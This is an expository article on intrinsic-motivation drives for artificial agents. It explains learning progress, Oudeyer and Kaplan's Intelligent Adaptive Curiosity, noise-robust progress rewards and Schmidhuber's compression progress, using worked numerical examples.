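# Learning progress and compression progress as general drives for discovery

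## What a progress drive is and what is claimed for it

A progress drive motivates an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulated world, by rewarding it for getting better at predicting, compressing or controlling what it encounters, without anyone setting it a task. The agent therefore learns to seek out situations where it can still improve. Developmental roboticists, who build robots that learn somewhat as infants do, call this improvement learning progress, meaning the recent fall in a learner's error, or rise in its success, on one kind of situation or task. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a closely related measure, compression progress, which counts the bits an agent saves when an improved compressor re-encodes the same history of experience.

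### Task rewards and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot sitting among objects, within reach of a joystick that controls a toy crane, which can push a ball. An engineer who wants the ball to move forward fast might base the reward on the ball's speed and direction, and give none while the ball lies still. The robot would almost never receive this task reward, because most random sequences of motor commands never touch the joystick. A robot that has only ever received zeros has no information about how to change its behaviour.

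An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a reward that the agent computes only from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. In an experiment Oudeyer describes, a robot set itself goals such as moving its hand in some direction, pushing the joystick or shifting the crane, and it practised whichever goal it was making the most progress on. It began with its hand, ran into the joystick as a side effect, went on to the crane, and after a few hours could move the ball, although nobody had told it that the ball mattered.

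The same algorithm can turn intrinsic or external reward into behaviour; only the source of the reward differs. If a system rewards itself for reaching a subgoal only because that subgoal leads to external reward, Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, does not count the internal reward as intrinsic.

### The loop

A progress-driven agent has three parts. The learner is a predictor or compressor, together with its training algorithm and its measure of error. The progress measure turns the learner's improvement into a number. The controller chooses the actions and receives that number as its reward.

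Suppose the agent shakes a rattle. The learner predicts the sound, and the training algorithm adjusts the predictor after the sound arrives. The progress measure then compares the errors of the old and new predictors on the same experience. If the error was 0.8 before the adjustment and is 0.5 after it, the controller receives a reward of 0.3 and becomes more likely to shake the rattle again. If the error is still 0.8, the controller receives no reward. Schmidhuber insists that both predictors be tested on the same data. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out that a robot that only compares its current error with its error a moment ago can get reward by switching from a hard activity to an easy one, without learning anything.

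The controller must also predict where the learner will make progress before it has made any there. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new pattern that the learner can pick up easily, and every blue box holds random noise. After opening a few of each, the controller can learn a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. Reward for past progress can thus guide the agent to places it has never visited, provided that something visible distinguishes them.

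### A dark room, a noisy screen and a toy

It may seem simpler to reward surprise. To see why many researchers do not, imagine the agent in a building with three rooms. One is completely dark. One has a screen that shows white noise, like an untuned television. In the last lies a toy that responds to handling in a regular way which the agent does not yet know. (Schmidhuber himself uses the dark and the noise as a pair of examples.)

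An agent rewarded for prediction error soon leaves the dark, where its error drops to zero almost at once. It stays interested in the toy for a while, but it never loses interest in the screen, because no amount of training helps it predict the next frame, so the error and the reward stay high. A reward for novelty works no better, since practically every frame of noise is new to the agent. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, though it can occur without a television. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall and bounce off unpredictably. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. Whether something counts as noise therefore depends on the learner as well as on the world.

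An agent rewarded for accurate predictions goes to a dark room and stays, because it can predict everything there. Schmidhuber raises this objection to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, whose agents act to make their surroundings predictable. Friston and his colleagues had already raised it themselves.

A progress drive rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error. In the dark room the error is already zero, and in front of the screen it stays high, so neither gives any reward. With the toy the error starts high and falls, so the agent is rewarded until it has mastered the toy. The toy then gives no more reward than the dark room, and the agent moves on. *Intrinsically motivated machines*, by Kaplan and Oudeyer, works through an idealised version with four situations: one the agent can already predict, one it never will, and two it can learn at different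 speeds. The agent goes to the faster of the two learnable situations, stays until its error levels off, and then switches to the slower one. The rule therefore leads the agent from easy to hard without a hand-written curriculum.

This argument holds for true learning progress, but a working agent can only estimate it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still classes reliable exploration in the presence of noisy screens as an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) treats learning progress as an abstract target that prediction error, and the change in prediction error, only approximate. A network's error may stay flat or even rise for a time while the network is still reorganising itself, and a measure based on error alone will then show no progress, or negative progress. Learners that adapt by taking in a growing record of events, rather than by changing their weights, face a different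 obstacle. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that their prediction errors cannot in general supply the reward, because calculating it requires the learner's error on events it has already seen.

### Origins

In the 1950s, before such drives were built into machines, some psychologists tried to explain exploration by adding it to the list of bodily drives, beside hunger and pain. Robert White objected in 1959 that the urge to explore is never sated and does not arise from a deficit in the body's tissues, as Kaplan and Oudeyer recount. Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity set off exploration, and observed that the most rewarding situations are neither familiar nor wholly new, but he gave no way to compute this intermediate level of novelty. Oudeyer and Kaplan later based their own definition on his theory in *How can we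 define intrinsic motivation?*

Schmidhuber's first curious controller, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to its predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant room for improvement. A year later, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) replaced the error with the improvement expected from further training. He reports a test in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The curious system's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of a system exploring at random. The world was tiny, and the score counted only the reactions that the experimenters knew to be predictable, but the mechanism worked as expected. It also gave a plain meaning to Berlyne's middle ground between the familiar and the strange, because an agent that goes where its error is dropping doesn't need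 a preset ratio of the two.

In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, applied the idea to physical robots with an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It tracks progress separately in different regions of the robot's experience. They were less interested in speed than in whether stages of development would appear without anyone scripting them, a question they wrote that earlier work on artificial curiosity had ignored. Schmidhuber disagreed, and pointed to systems he had built between 1997 and 2002 that went through several stages.

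### What proponents claim

Proponents make three claims for the drive, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

Proponents claim that a progress drive needs no task target. Oudeyer and colleagues argue that a robot that keeps learning all its life should acquire thousands of skills, and that under the usual method an engineer would have to write a reward for each, along with a series of easier versions of the task. Engineers are also bad at guessing what will be easy for a machine to learn. Schmidhuber compares the progress drive with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's discovery program, which judged its ideas by a measure of interestingness that Lenat had programmed in advance. The measure suited the program's ideas less and less as new concepts accumulated, and the program stagnated. A progress measure has no such fixed standard, because what is easy to learn next changes as the learner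 learns.

Proponents also claim that a progress drive works in any domain. Schmidhuber goes furthest, arguing in 2008 that compression progress accounts for essential aspects of science, art, music and humour. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that lets a physicist describe many falling apples in fewer bits. In music, a listener tires of a song after ten hearings in a row, but also turns away from one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange. These explanations are suggestive but easy to supply after the fact. Schmidhuber calls them informal and proposes experiments on human subjects that could test them. By his own account in 2010, the machines behind the claim had had only a few hours of very simple experience in limited artificial worlds. He also concedes that one can always design an environment in which seeking regularities makes an agent do worse, but he assumes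 that the real world is benign enough for this not to matter much.

The last claim is that the drive never runs out. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper ends with a recipe for an agent that "never stops generating" new and surprising data, which requires only an improving model of the world and a general reinforcement learner. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) notes that others have argued for intrinsic motivation as a crucial mechanism of open-ended development in humans. But Schmidhuber also writes that intrinsic reward eventually vanishes wherever nothing new remains to learn. In the building with three rooms, an agent that has mastered the toy finds all the rooms equally dull. The claim therefore holds only if the world still contains regularities to discover and the learner can find them. Belikov thinks that every reward based on information can trap an agent in some local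 routine, such as flipping a switch with many settings, and that the solution probably has to come from the environment, for instance from a limited supply of energy. His switch traps an agent that seeks control over its surroundings, but a progress-driven agent would lose interest soon after it could predict every setting, so the example does not show whether progress drives can be trapped.

### How a designer's aims could return

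The counter-claim is that, although nobody writes down a target, the designer's aims still influence the agent through the choice of learner, error measure and task space. The task space is the set of situations, goals or tasks on which the agent can make progress.

The drive's own advocates say that where a learner finds progress depends on the learner as well as its environment. Kaplan and Oudeyer call situations of maximal progress "progress niches", which they say depend on the environment and on the robot's body, its sensors, the features it can detect, its prediction algorithm and its stage of development. Schmidhuber similarly argues that a theory of good art has to take the observer as a parameter, since people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than people who have not. In 2010 he listed the decisions a builder has to make, including whether the learner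 predicts every sensory input or a preselected part, whether its score covers its whole history or only the recent past, and whether the controller can produce only movements or can also manipulate internal symbols.

The robot with the joystick shows how much such decisions can matter. It had no concept of a tool and discovered for itself that one object could move another, but it perceived the position and movement of each object separately, so somebody had already divided its world into objects. An earlier robot, a four-legged one on a play mat, ended a run of about half a day by vocalising at a second robot and listening to its imitations. Kaplan and Oudeyer stress that they had not programmed this interest in vocal exchange, though they had programmed the second robot to answer.

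The question of what to predict is harder to avoid for agents built on large language models. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, observe that a robot's surroundings give it a default, which is to predict what happens next. An agent exploring scientific literature or a large collection of software has no such default, so someone or something must decide what is worth predicting. They call an agent curious if it investigates a domain that people have given it, but reserve "open-ended" for agents that also come up with what they investigate.

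Schmidhuber separates the objective, finding data that the agent can model better than before, from the means of reaching it, which include the choice of a particular compressor or controller. The rival view is that there is no definite objective until someone has picked the learner, because progress always depends on the learner, the measure and the tasks.

This dispute can't be settled in general, but it becomes tractable for any single part of the system if we ask whether changing that part affects only how fast the agent learns or also what it learns. A faster processor would let the agent in the three rooms master the toy sooner, without otherwise changing what it learns. But if the toy's only regularity is in its colours, an agent with a black-and-white camera would see only noise and have nothing to learn from it. The same question applies to the progress measure, the learner, the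 task space, any mechanism that generates new tasks, and the algorithm the controller uses to maximise its reward.

An agent with a limited lifetime may run out of time to learn what it learns slowly, so a choice that affects its learning speed can also affect what it learns. When a choice does change what the agent learns, that shows only that the choice could serve an aim. For example, an engineer may have fitted a black-and-white camera because it was cheap, and so narrowed the agent's discoveries without intending to.

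## How falling error becomes a reward

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the algorithm Oudeyer and Kaplan developed for their robots, is simple enough to work through by hand. Its main difficulty is determining which of the robot's past errors are fair to compare with its present one, and this problem recurs in every later progress reward.

### From stored examples to a reward

At each step, the learner predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its current sensor readings and motor settings, all of which are numbers. After the robot acts, it stores these numbers and the sensor readings that followed as one example, and it keeps every example.

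At first all the examples belong to a single region. When a region holds 250 examples, the algorithm cuts it in two. Oudeyer and Kaplan chose this threshold for their first version in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*. The algorithm looks for the cut, along any sensor or motor channel, that leaves the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Suppose a toy stops whenever the robot beeps above a certain pitch, and otherwise keeps moving. A cut at that pitch gives two sets, each with similar outcomes, so the algorithm will favour it. Each half can split again later. Nobody tells the robot which kinds of activity exist, though the cuts can only run along the channels its builder supplied.

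Each region has its own predictor, which Oudeyer and colleagues call an expert. Their expert finds the most similar stored example and predicts the same outcome, though a neural network could be used instead. They preferred many small predictors to a single large one because one learner that moves between very different activities tends to forget what it learned in the earlier ones.

Whenever the robot acts in a region, the algorithm squares the difference between the predicted and the actual readings and adds the result to that region's list of errors. The list counts visits and ignores the time between them, so two neighbouring entries may lie many steps apart in the robot's life. Progress is the fall in the smoothed error:

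E(t) = [e(t) + e(t − 1) + … + e(t − 25)] / 26

L(t) = E(t − 15) − E(t)

Here e(t) is the error on the region's latest visit, E(t) is the average of that error and the 25 before it, and L(t) is the learning progress. The three researchers typically used 25 and 15 as the settings. The two averages share 11 errors, which cancel out, so L in effect compares the 15 newest of the last 41 errors with the 15 oldest. L is the robot's reward, which is positive when the error falls and negative when it rises.

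To choose its next action, the robot lists the possible actions, or a random sample if there are infinitely many, and finds the region each would fall into. It assumes that each region will yield as much progress as it did on the last visit, and takes the action with the highest expected progress. Sometimes it acts at random instead. Oudeyer and colleagues give 0.35 as the typical probability of a random action, though they mention 0.15 when discussing their simulation. Without random actions, the robot would have little chance of discovering that a neglected region had become worth visiting. A full reinforcement learner would also plan for later rewards, but they left planning out so that its biases would not make the effects of the progress signal harder to see.

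### Why each region needs its own list

Here are three regions with invented errors. To keep the arithmetic short, each average covers three errors instead of 26 and is compared with the average from three visits earlier.

| Region | Last six errors, oldest first | Older average | Recent average | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Mastered | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
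| Learnable | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The robot goes to the learnable region, although its recent errors there are smaller than in the noisy one.

Now suppose the robot keeps one list of errors for everything it does. It spends three steps in the noisy region, with errors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and then three in the mastered region, with errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The average error drops from 0.70 to 0.02, so the robot gets a reward of 0.68, more than three times the reward from the learnable region, even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a mobile robot that bumps into walls at random, then stops and looks at the wall, which is easy to predict because nothing moves.

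They expect such a robot to alternate between the two activities. But the formula also gives a penalty for returning to the bumps, because that raises the average error, and the penalty is about as large as the reward for stopping. When a robot looks one step ahead, every error in the global average except the newest is already fixed, so the action with the most predicted progress is always the one with the smallest expected error. The robot therefore prefers what it can already predict, even though the reward was meant to make it learn. If it keeps a separate list of errors for each region, the robot in front of the wall compares its error with the one from the last time it stood there. Both are small, so it gets no reward.

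Schmidhuber's test also compares like with like, by measuring error on the same event before and after learning. Oudeyer and colleagues object that a single event is open to chance fluctuations, and that the method only suits learners that change slowly. For example, a predictor that memorises its examples fails to predict a frame of static, stores the frame, and predicts it perfectly on the second test. Its error falls from 0.7 to zero, so the robot is rewarded for watching noise. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity avoids this problem by recording each error before the predictor has seen the outcome, but it depends on having sensible regions. A region that mixes something learnable with noise may show no progress until the algorithm splits it.

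### The robot and the three sounds

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the full algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot sets the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts its distance from the toy at the next step. At a low pitch, up to 0.33, the toy moves at random, so there is nothing to learn. At a middle pitch the toy stops, and the distance depends on the wheel speeds in a way the robot can learn with some work. At a high pitch, from 0.67, the toy jumps to the robot and the distance is always close to zero. The robot has no built-in information about these rules or about which of its three motor channels makes the sound.

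For the first 250 steps there is only one region, so all actions look equally promising and the robot makes every sound about equally often. The algorithm then makes its first cut, along the sound channel, which roughly separates the high sounds from the rest. The error for high sounds drops sharply, and the robot concentrates on them. In the other region the error rises because middle and low sounds are still mixed together. Random actions keep adding examples to that region, and around step 320 a second cut separates the middle sounds from the low ones. The error for low sounds climbs to a plateau while the error for middle sounds starts to fall. Once the robot can predict the high sounds almost perfectly, it moves on to the middle ones and begins to divide them by wheel speed. It largely avoids the random zone throughout.

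The researchers then compared this robot with one that acted at random and one that always chose the action with the largest expected error. Every 100 actions, they froze the learner and tested it on a separate set of examples. At first the random robot learned fastest, because a third of its actions fell in the middle zone while the curious robot was still exploring the easy sounds. From about 3,000 actions on, the curious robot spent 85 percent of its time in the middle zone.

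They repeated the experiment 100 times and measured when the error stopped falling. This took the curious robot 4,583 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 452, and the random robot 11,980, with a standard deviation of 561. The curious robot therefore learned about 2.6 times faster, and its final error was slightly lower. They give no such averages for the robot that sought large errors, only a typical curve.

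All the test examples came from the middle zone, which the authors call "the part which we know is interesting". The robot was not told this, so the result is fair evidence that a progress reward can find a learnable zone. But the figure of 2.6 measures how fast the robot learned what the researchers had already decided was worth learning. It also depends on how they divided the robot's world into zones. If the random zone had filled nine tenths of the scale, acting at random would have looked far worse, and with no random or trivial zones, a progress reward would have helped little.

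In the same paper they argue that scores on predefined tasks are a poor way to evaluate autonomous development, and suggest alternatives such as the total progress a robot has made by its own measure. They also concede that the set-up was too simple to show more than one transition between stages, a limitation they addressed with the robot on the play mat.

### Progress on goals

A robot might learn to predict exactly how another robot will pass by without being able to control it. A measure of prediction would reward the first robot for watching, while competence progress, which tracks how well the agent reaches its goals, would not. Oudeyer describes a joystick robot that chose its goals by competence progress in surroundings that included another moving robot it could not influence.

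Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) revised the original algorithm to make it more robust, and a later version of theirs, SAGG-RIAC, applies it to goals. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes over its formula:

CP = | sum of the last N scores − sum of the N scores before those | / 2N

In that work the agent has to reach target positions, and the tasks differ in how accurately it must do so. Every 1,000 steps the program tests the agent on ten random targets at each level of accuracy and records the share it reached. With N = 3, if the scores run 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, the first three sum to 0.9 and the last three to 1.8, so the progress is (1.8 − 0.9) / 6 = 0.15.

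The vertical bars make this absolute learning progress, which measures the size of a change whether it is a gain or a loss. Neural networks often lose one skill while they learn another. Suppose an agent's scores on a task it had mastered are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4. The signed progress is about −0.18, so an agent that seeks gains would avoid the task and keep forgetting it. The absolute value is 0.18, higher than for the improving task, so the agent returns to practise. The 2018 paper claims that this avoids catastrophic forgetting, but the measure can only respond after the scores have begun to fall.

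*TeachMyAgent* (2021), a benchmark for programs that choose training tasks for a learner, includes a test in which the learner is reset partway through and loses its skills. ALP-GMM, which selects tasks by absolute learning progress, did well. Two other methods, GoalGAN and SPDL, did poorly however much expert knowledge they were given. GoalGAN keeps a store of goals that used to be of medium difficulty, and these were too hard for a learner starting again. SPDL gradually shifts its tasks towards a target distribution and can't easily go back. But ADR, which widens or narrows the range of tasks according to the learner's performance, also did well, so a method can handle a reset without using absolute learning progress.

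The absolute value also makes the measure sensitive to noise again. If success on a task is pure luck, with a chance of one in two, the score over ten attempts scatters around 0.5, and with N = 3 the formula gives an average progress of about 0.05, no matter how long the agent practices. In a signed measure, these fluctuations would cancel over time. A task on which the success rate rises by one percentage point per test has a true progress of only 0.015. An agent that chooses tasks by this formula could therefore spend more time on the task of pure luck than on a skill it is slowly acquiring.

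*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which trained an agent in the game Minecraft, uses a different estimate of progress. It keeps two running averages of the success rate on each task, one that responds quickly and one that responds slowly, and takes the difference. The difference grows when the agent starts to improve, stays level while it improves steadily, and returns to zero when it has nothing more to learn. The training program then gives extra weight to tasks with a low success rate, because the researchers wanted the agent to learn many tasks rather than a few very well. This weighting is an explicit design choice, since the idea of progress does not itself favour breadth over depth.

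### Noise, lag and the length of the window

In the table above, the noisy region showed exactly zero progress because I chose its errors to balance.

Real errors rarely do. If the next error there happened to be 0.2, the recent average would drop to 0.50 and the older one to 0.67, giving the region a progress of 0.17, almost as much as the learnable one. With averages over 26 errors, the same lucky guess would change the result by only about 0.02. Longer averages reduce the effect of chance, but they also respond more slowly to real change. With the settings of 15 and 25, a region keeps producing a small reward for up to 40 visits after its error has stopped falling. Oudeyer and Kaplan's first version averaged over 150 errors and looked back another 150, so its delay was about 300 visits.

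The length of the window also affects what the robot learns, not only how fast it learns. Suppose the errors in a region have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average error falls by 0.0001 with each visit. With the 2007 settings, the true progress is 0.0015, but chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.04, so the region looks like noise. Just to make the signal as large as the chance variation, the robot would have to compare two averages of 200 errors each. A builder who shortens the window to make the robot more responsive therefore also rules out subjects that take long practice.

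There is a further delay because the robot gets new measurements only from its own actions. If a region looks dull because of a run of bad luck, the robot stays away, and the poor estimate remains until a random action brings the robot back. This problem persists in current practice. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates learning progress as the slope of a straight line fitted to at most seven recent success rates, all from the last 12 rounds of training. When a task has produced no new results, the program keeps the old estimate.

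Even an accurate signal is hard for the controller to learn from, because the reward for any one behaviour fades as the agent repeats it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which models zebrafish exploration, describes a reward that compares a current model of the world with a lagging copy that has not yet learned from the latest events. This reward also fades quickly for any single strategy, so an agent that has just learned to approach the toy must then learn to leave it.

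### Progress rewards that resist noise

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trains two neural networks. The first predicts the next observation from the present one and the agent's action. The second learns from the errors that the first made before its latest update, and predicts how large an error the older version would have made in the present situation. The reward is the difference:

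r = predicted error of the older model − actual error of the current model

Both errors are logarithms of the mean squared error. The older and current models do equally badly on static, so the reward there averages zero. The second network replaces the region lists, but it learns which situations are alike instead of dividing the robot's experience into regions. Oudeyer and colleagues had questioned this approach in 2007, because errors change quickly as the learner improves, and a network could wrongly extend its estimate from one situation to another.

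The paper also relates the reward to information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts a learner's probabilities over hypotheses. Under its assumptions, which include noise following the same bell curve everywhere, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least as large as a fixed multiple of it. If the agent used the error of a single earlier model instead of an expected error, the reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something. The paper calls its reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem's lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain.

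The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for falling error dropped to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random digits until then. A method that rewards distance from past observations kept rewarding the random digits throughout.

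In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the method reached 1,434 places on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. It did best under both kinds of noise, but without noise the competing distance-based method did slightly better, reaching 1,276 places.

In MountainCar, a standard control problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the researchers added an action that replaced the car's true readings with random numbers. The progress-based method covered 76.5 percent of the possible states without this distraction and 67.0 percent with it. Four other methods covered more states without the distraction, so progress rewards seem to be a disadvantage when there is no noise. With the distraction, one of those four, which rewards disagreement among several predictors, fell from 91.2 to 61.0 percent, and another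 fell from 90.9 to 12.8. The progress-based method's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is small, given that the results rest on five runs and its own scores had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

The method also led in four of six comparisons on Atari video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while a well-known novelty-based method needed 50 million. The distractions in these experiments were purely random, mostly images unrelated to the game. They didn't include regular events that the learner is too weak to predict, such as the robot's bounce off the wall.

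*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proposes a reward based on later predictions, because a learner that adapts by reading a growing record can't easily be retested on what it has just seen. The reward measures how much better the learner predicts everything that follows when the latest observation is in its record than when that observation is masked. This avoids rewarding the agent for memorising static, but it introduces a bias. If a dot wanders at random in small steps, seeing where it is now always helps the agent predict where it will be next, so the reward continues long after the agent has learned how the dot moves. The paper proves that this bias does not vanish however long the record grows. But when each outcome depends only on the chosen action and on fixed unknown facts, as when a scientist picks one independent experiment after another, the bias does vanish,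 and the reward approaches the true information gain as the record lengthens.

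## How shorter descriptions become a reward

A predictor that has memorised a frame of static predicts it correctly on the second test, so an agent rewarded for falling error can earn reward from noise. Schmidhuber's theory in *Driven by Compression Progress* and its appendix prevents this by also counting the size of the predictor. The agent's score is the length, in bits, of its whole description of everything it has observed.

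Any predictor can be used to compress the agent's history. If it gets most of the history right, the agent can rebuild the history from the predictor and a list of its mistakes. If it gives probabilities, the agent can use short codes for events the predictor gives a high probability and long codes for the rest, so that an event given a probability of one in eight takes three bits. A better predictor therefore gives a shorter description, unless the predictor's own extra length cancels the saving.

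### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber starts with a narrow definition of beauty. Among things an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one the observer can encode in the fewest bits, given what it already knows. Without the restriction to comparable things, a blank wall would count as more beautiful than any face. Someone who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face by its deviations from it, so a face close to the prototype takes few bits. Schmidhuber also attributes many people's preference for faces like their own to seeing themselves in the mirror every day, but this is a conjecture.

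Interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows while the observer learns. One example in Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) is his own line drawing of a butterfly and a vase with a flower. Every line is part of a circle, and each point where two circles of equal size touch or intersect is the centre of two more, one the same size and one half as large. Most viewers soon notice that the curves fit together, though few can state the rule. The drawing interests them while they work it out, because they need fewer and fewer bits to describe it. Once their description stops getting shorter, they find the drawing boring, though it is still beautiful.

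Schmidhuber's examples show that he considers data more beautiful when they take fewer bits to encode, although the 2008 paper's definition, read literally, makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, so static would be the most beautiful sight. Interestingness is then the speed at which the number of bits falls.

### Old length minus new length

The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations. Schmidhuber thinks this is realistic even for people. If half of the brain's synapses held six bits each, a person could record a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, which he compares to a film of reasonable resolution.

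A compressor p is a program that reproduces the history h, and the simplest measure of its performance is its length:

C(p, h) = length of p in bits

The shortest possible length is essentially the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. (Schmidhuber uses a variant in which the program's output only has to start with the history.) No algorithm can compute this number in general, so a real agent doesn't know how much further it could shorten its description.

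The reward is the old length minus the new length, on the same history:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤ t + 1))

Here p(t) is the compressor at time t, and h(≤ t + 1) is the history through the newest observation. The 2007 version has the two terms in the opposite order, so simply subtracting them would punish progress. Schmidhuber also allows other ways of comparing the two lengths.

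Suppose an agent presses a button, and a lamp lights up or stays dark in a pattern that repeats every eight presses. In the agent's programming language, the instruction to print a list costs 10 bits, so spelling out n presses takes 10 + n bits. The instruction to repeat a block costs 30 bits and the block itself 8, so the rule takes 38 bits however often the agent presses. (These prices are invented.)

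| Presses so far | Spelled out | Repeating rule | Bits saved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 | 38 | −12 |
| 28 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 64 | 74 | 38 | 36 |
| 128 | 138 | 38 | 100 |

If the agent finds the rule after 64 presses, it earns 36 bits. After 16 presses it has already seen the whole pattern twice, but the rule would make its description longer, so it does better to keep the list. Because the description includes the length of the rule, the agent needs more evidence before it accepts a pattern. If the lamp is random, the agent could store all 64 presses in its predictor and then predict them perfectly, but this would only move 64 bits from the list into the predictor. The description would be no shorter, and the agent would earn nothing.

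Schmidhuber also gives a version that charges for running time:

C(p, h) = length of p + log₂(running time of p)

Halving a program's running time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. This penalty for running time is small, since the lamp rule could take almost 69 billion times as long as the list before it lost its 36-bit advantage. The agent can therefore also earn a reward without shortening its description. For example, it earns 10 bits if it finds a way to compute the same history 1,024 times faster.

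### How the compressor pays the controller

Measuring both compressors on the whole history takes time, so Schmidhuber lets the compressor and the controller run side by side. At every step the controller chooses an action, observes the result and checks whether the compressor has sent a reward. If not, it counts the reward as zero. It learns from the outcome either way. Meanwhile the compressor repeats a cycle:

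1. It saves its present version as the old compressor and reads the history so far.
2. It measures the length of that history under the old compressor, which may take many steps.
3. It trains on the history to obtain a new and, with luck, better compressor.
4. It measures the same history under the new compressor and pays the controller the difference.

This can delay the reward. Suppose the compressor reads the history at the 64th press and works on it for 40 steps, during which the agent goes to watch a noisy screen. The 36-bit reward then arrives while the agent is looking at static, and the controller has to work out that it came from the lamp. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such delays may be a heavy burden on the controller, and suggests adding an input signal that marks the start of each evaluation.

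He also lists as future work the question of when an agent can measure progress accurately without going back over its entire history so often. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity avoids these repeated passes, but only by comparing errors on different examples.

### What the three measures count

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) compare learning progress, information gain and compression progress in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, a paper mainly about when past progress predicts further progress. They point out that only compression progress normally penalizes larger models, and argue that the three measures overlap a good deal but none covers the others.

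The lamp shows how far apart they can be. Suppose the agent begins by thinking it equally likely that the lamp is random or that it follows a pattern of eight presses, and that it considers all 256 such patterns equally likely. After 64 presses the measures give these rewards:

| Measure | Lamp with a pattern | Random lamp, presses memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (fall in the share of wrong guesses on the same presses) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
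| Information gain | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Compression progress | 36 bits | 0 bits |

When the agent measures learning progress on presses it has already stored, the measure doesn't distinguish discovering a rule from memorizing the presses. Information gain gives one bit for discovering that the lamp is random and nothing afterwards. It gives nine bits for discovering the pattern, because the agent initially gave that pattern a chance of one in 512, and it would give no more after 6,000 presses. Compression progress depends on how much experience the rule helps the agent describe more briefly. An agent that finds the same rule after 128 presses gets 100 bits instead of 36, so a law that covers a lifetime of observations brings a far larger reward than an equally unexpected law about one afternoon.

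Information gain doesn't charge for the model because it is itself a measure of how much the model has changed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* derives a standard identity which, rearranged and put in bits, reads:

cost of the data in advance = cost of the data under the new beliefs + information gain

For the patterned lamp the sum is 9 = 0 + 9, and for the random lamp it is 65 = 64 + 1. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of sum to train a neural network that predicts a simulated robot's movements. The sum grows when the network fits the data poorly and when its beliefs move away from their starting point. This movement adds to the length a compressor tries to minimize, but it is the reward for an agent that seeks information.

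The model's own length can also drop out of the reward unintentionally. Schmidhuber's example of a better compressor is a neural network of the same size that predicts better. If all networks of that size count as equally long, their length cancels out when the agent subtracts the new description length from the old one. An agent whose network is large enough to memorise static would then be rewarded for memorising it. To prevent this, the measure has to count a network as longer when it has stored more, as the measure used by Houthooft and colleagues does.

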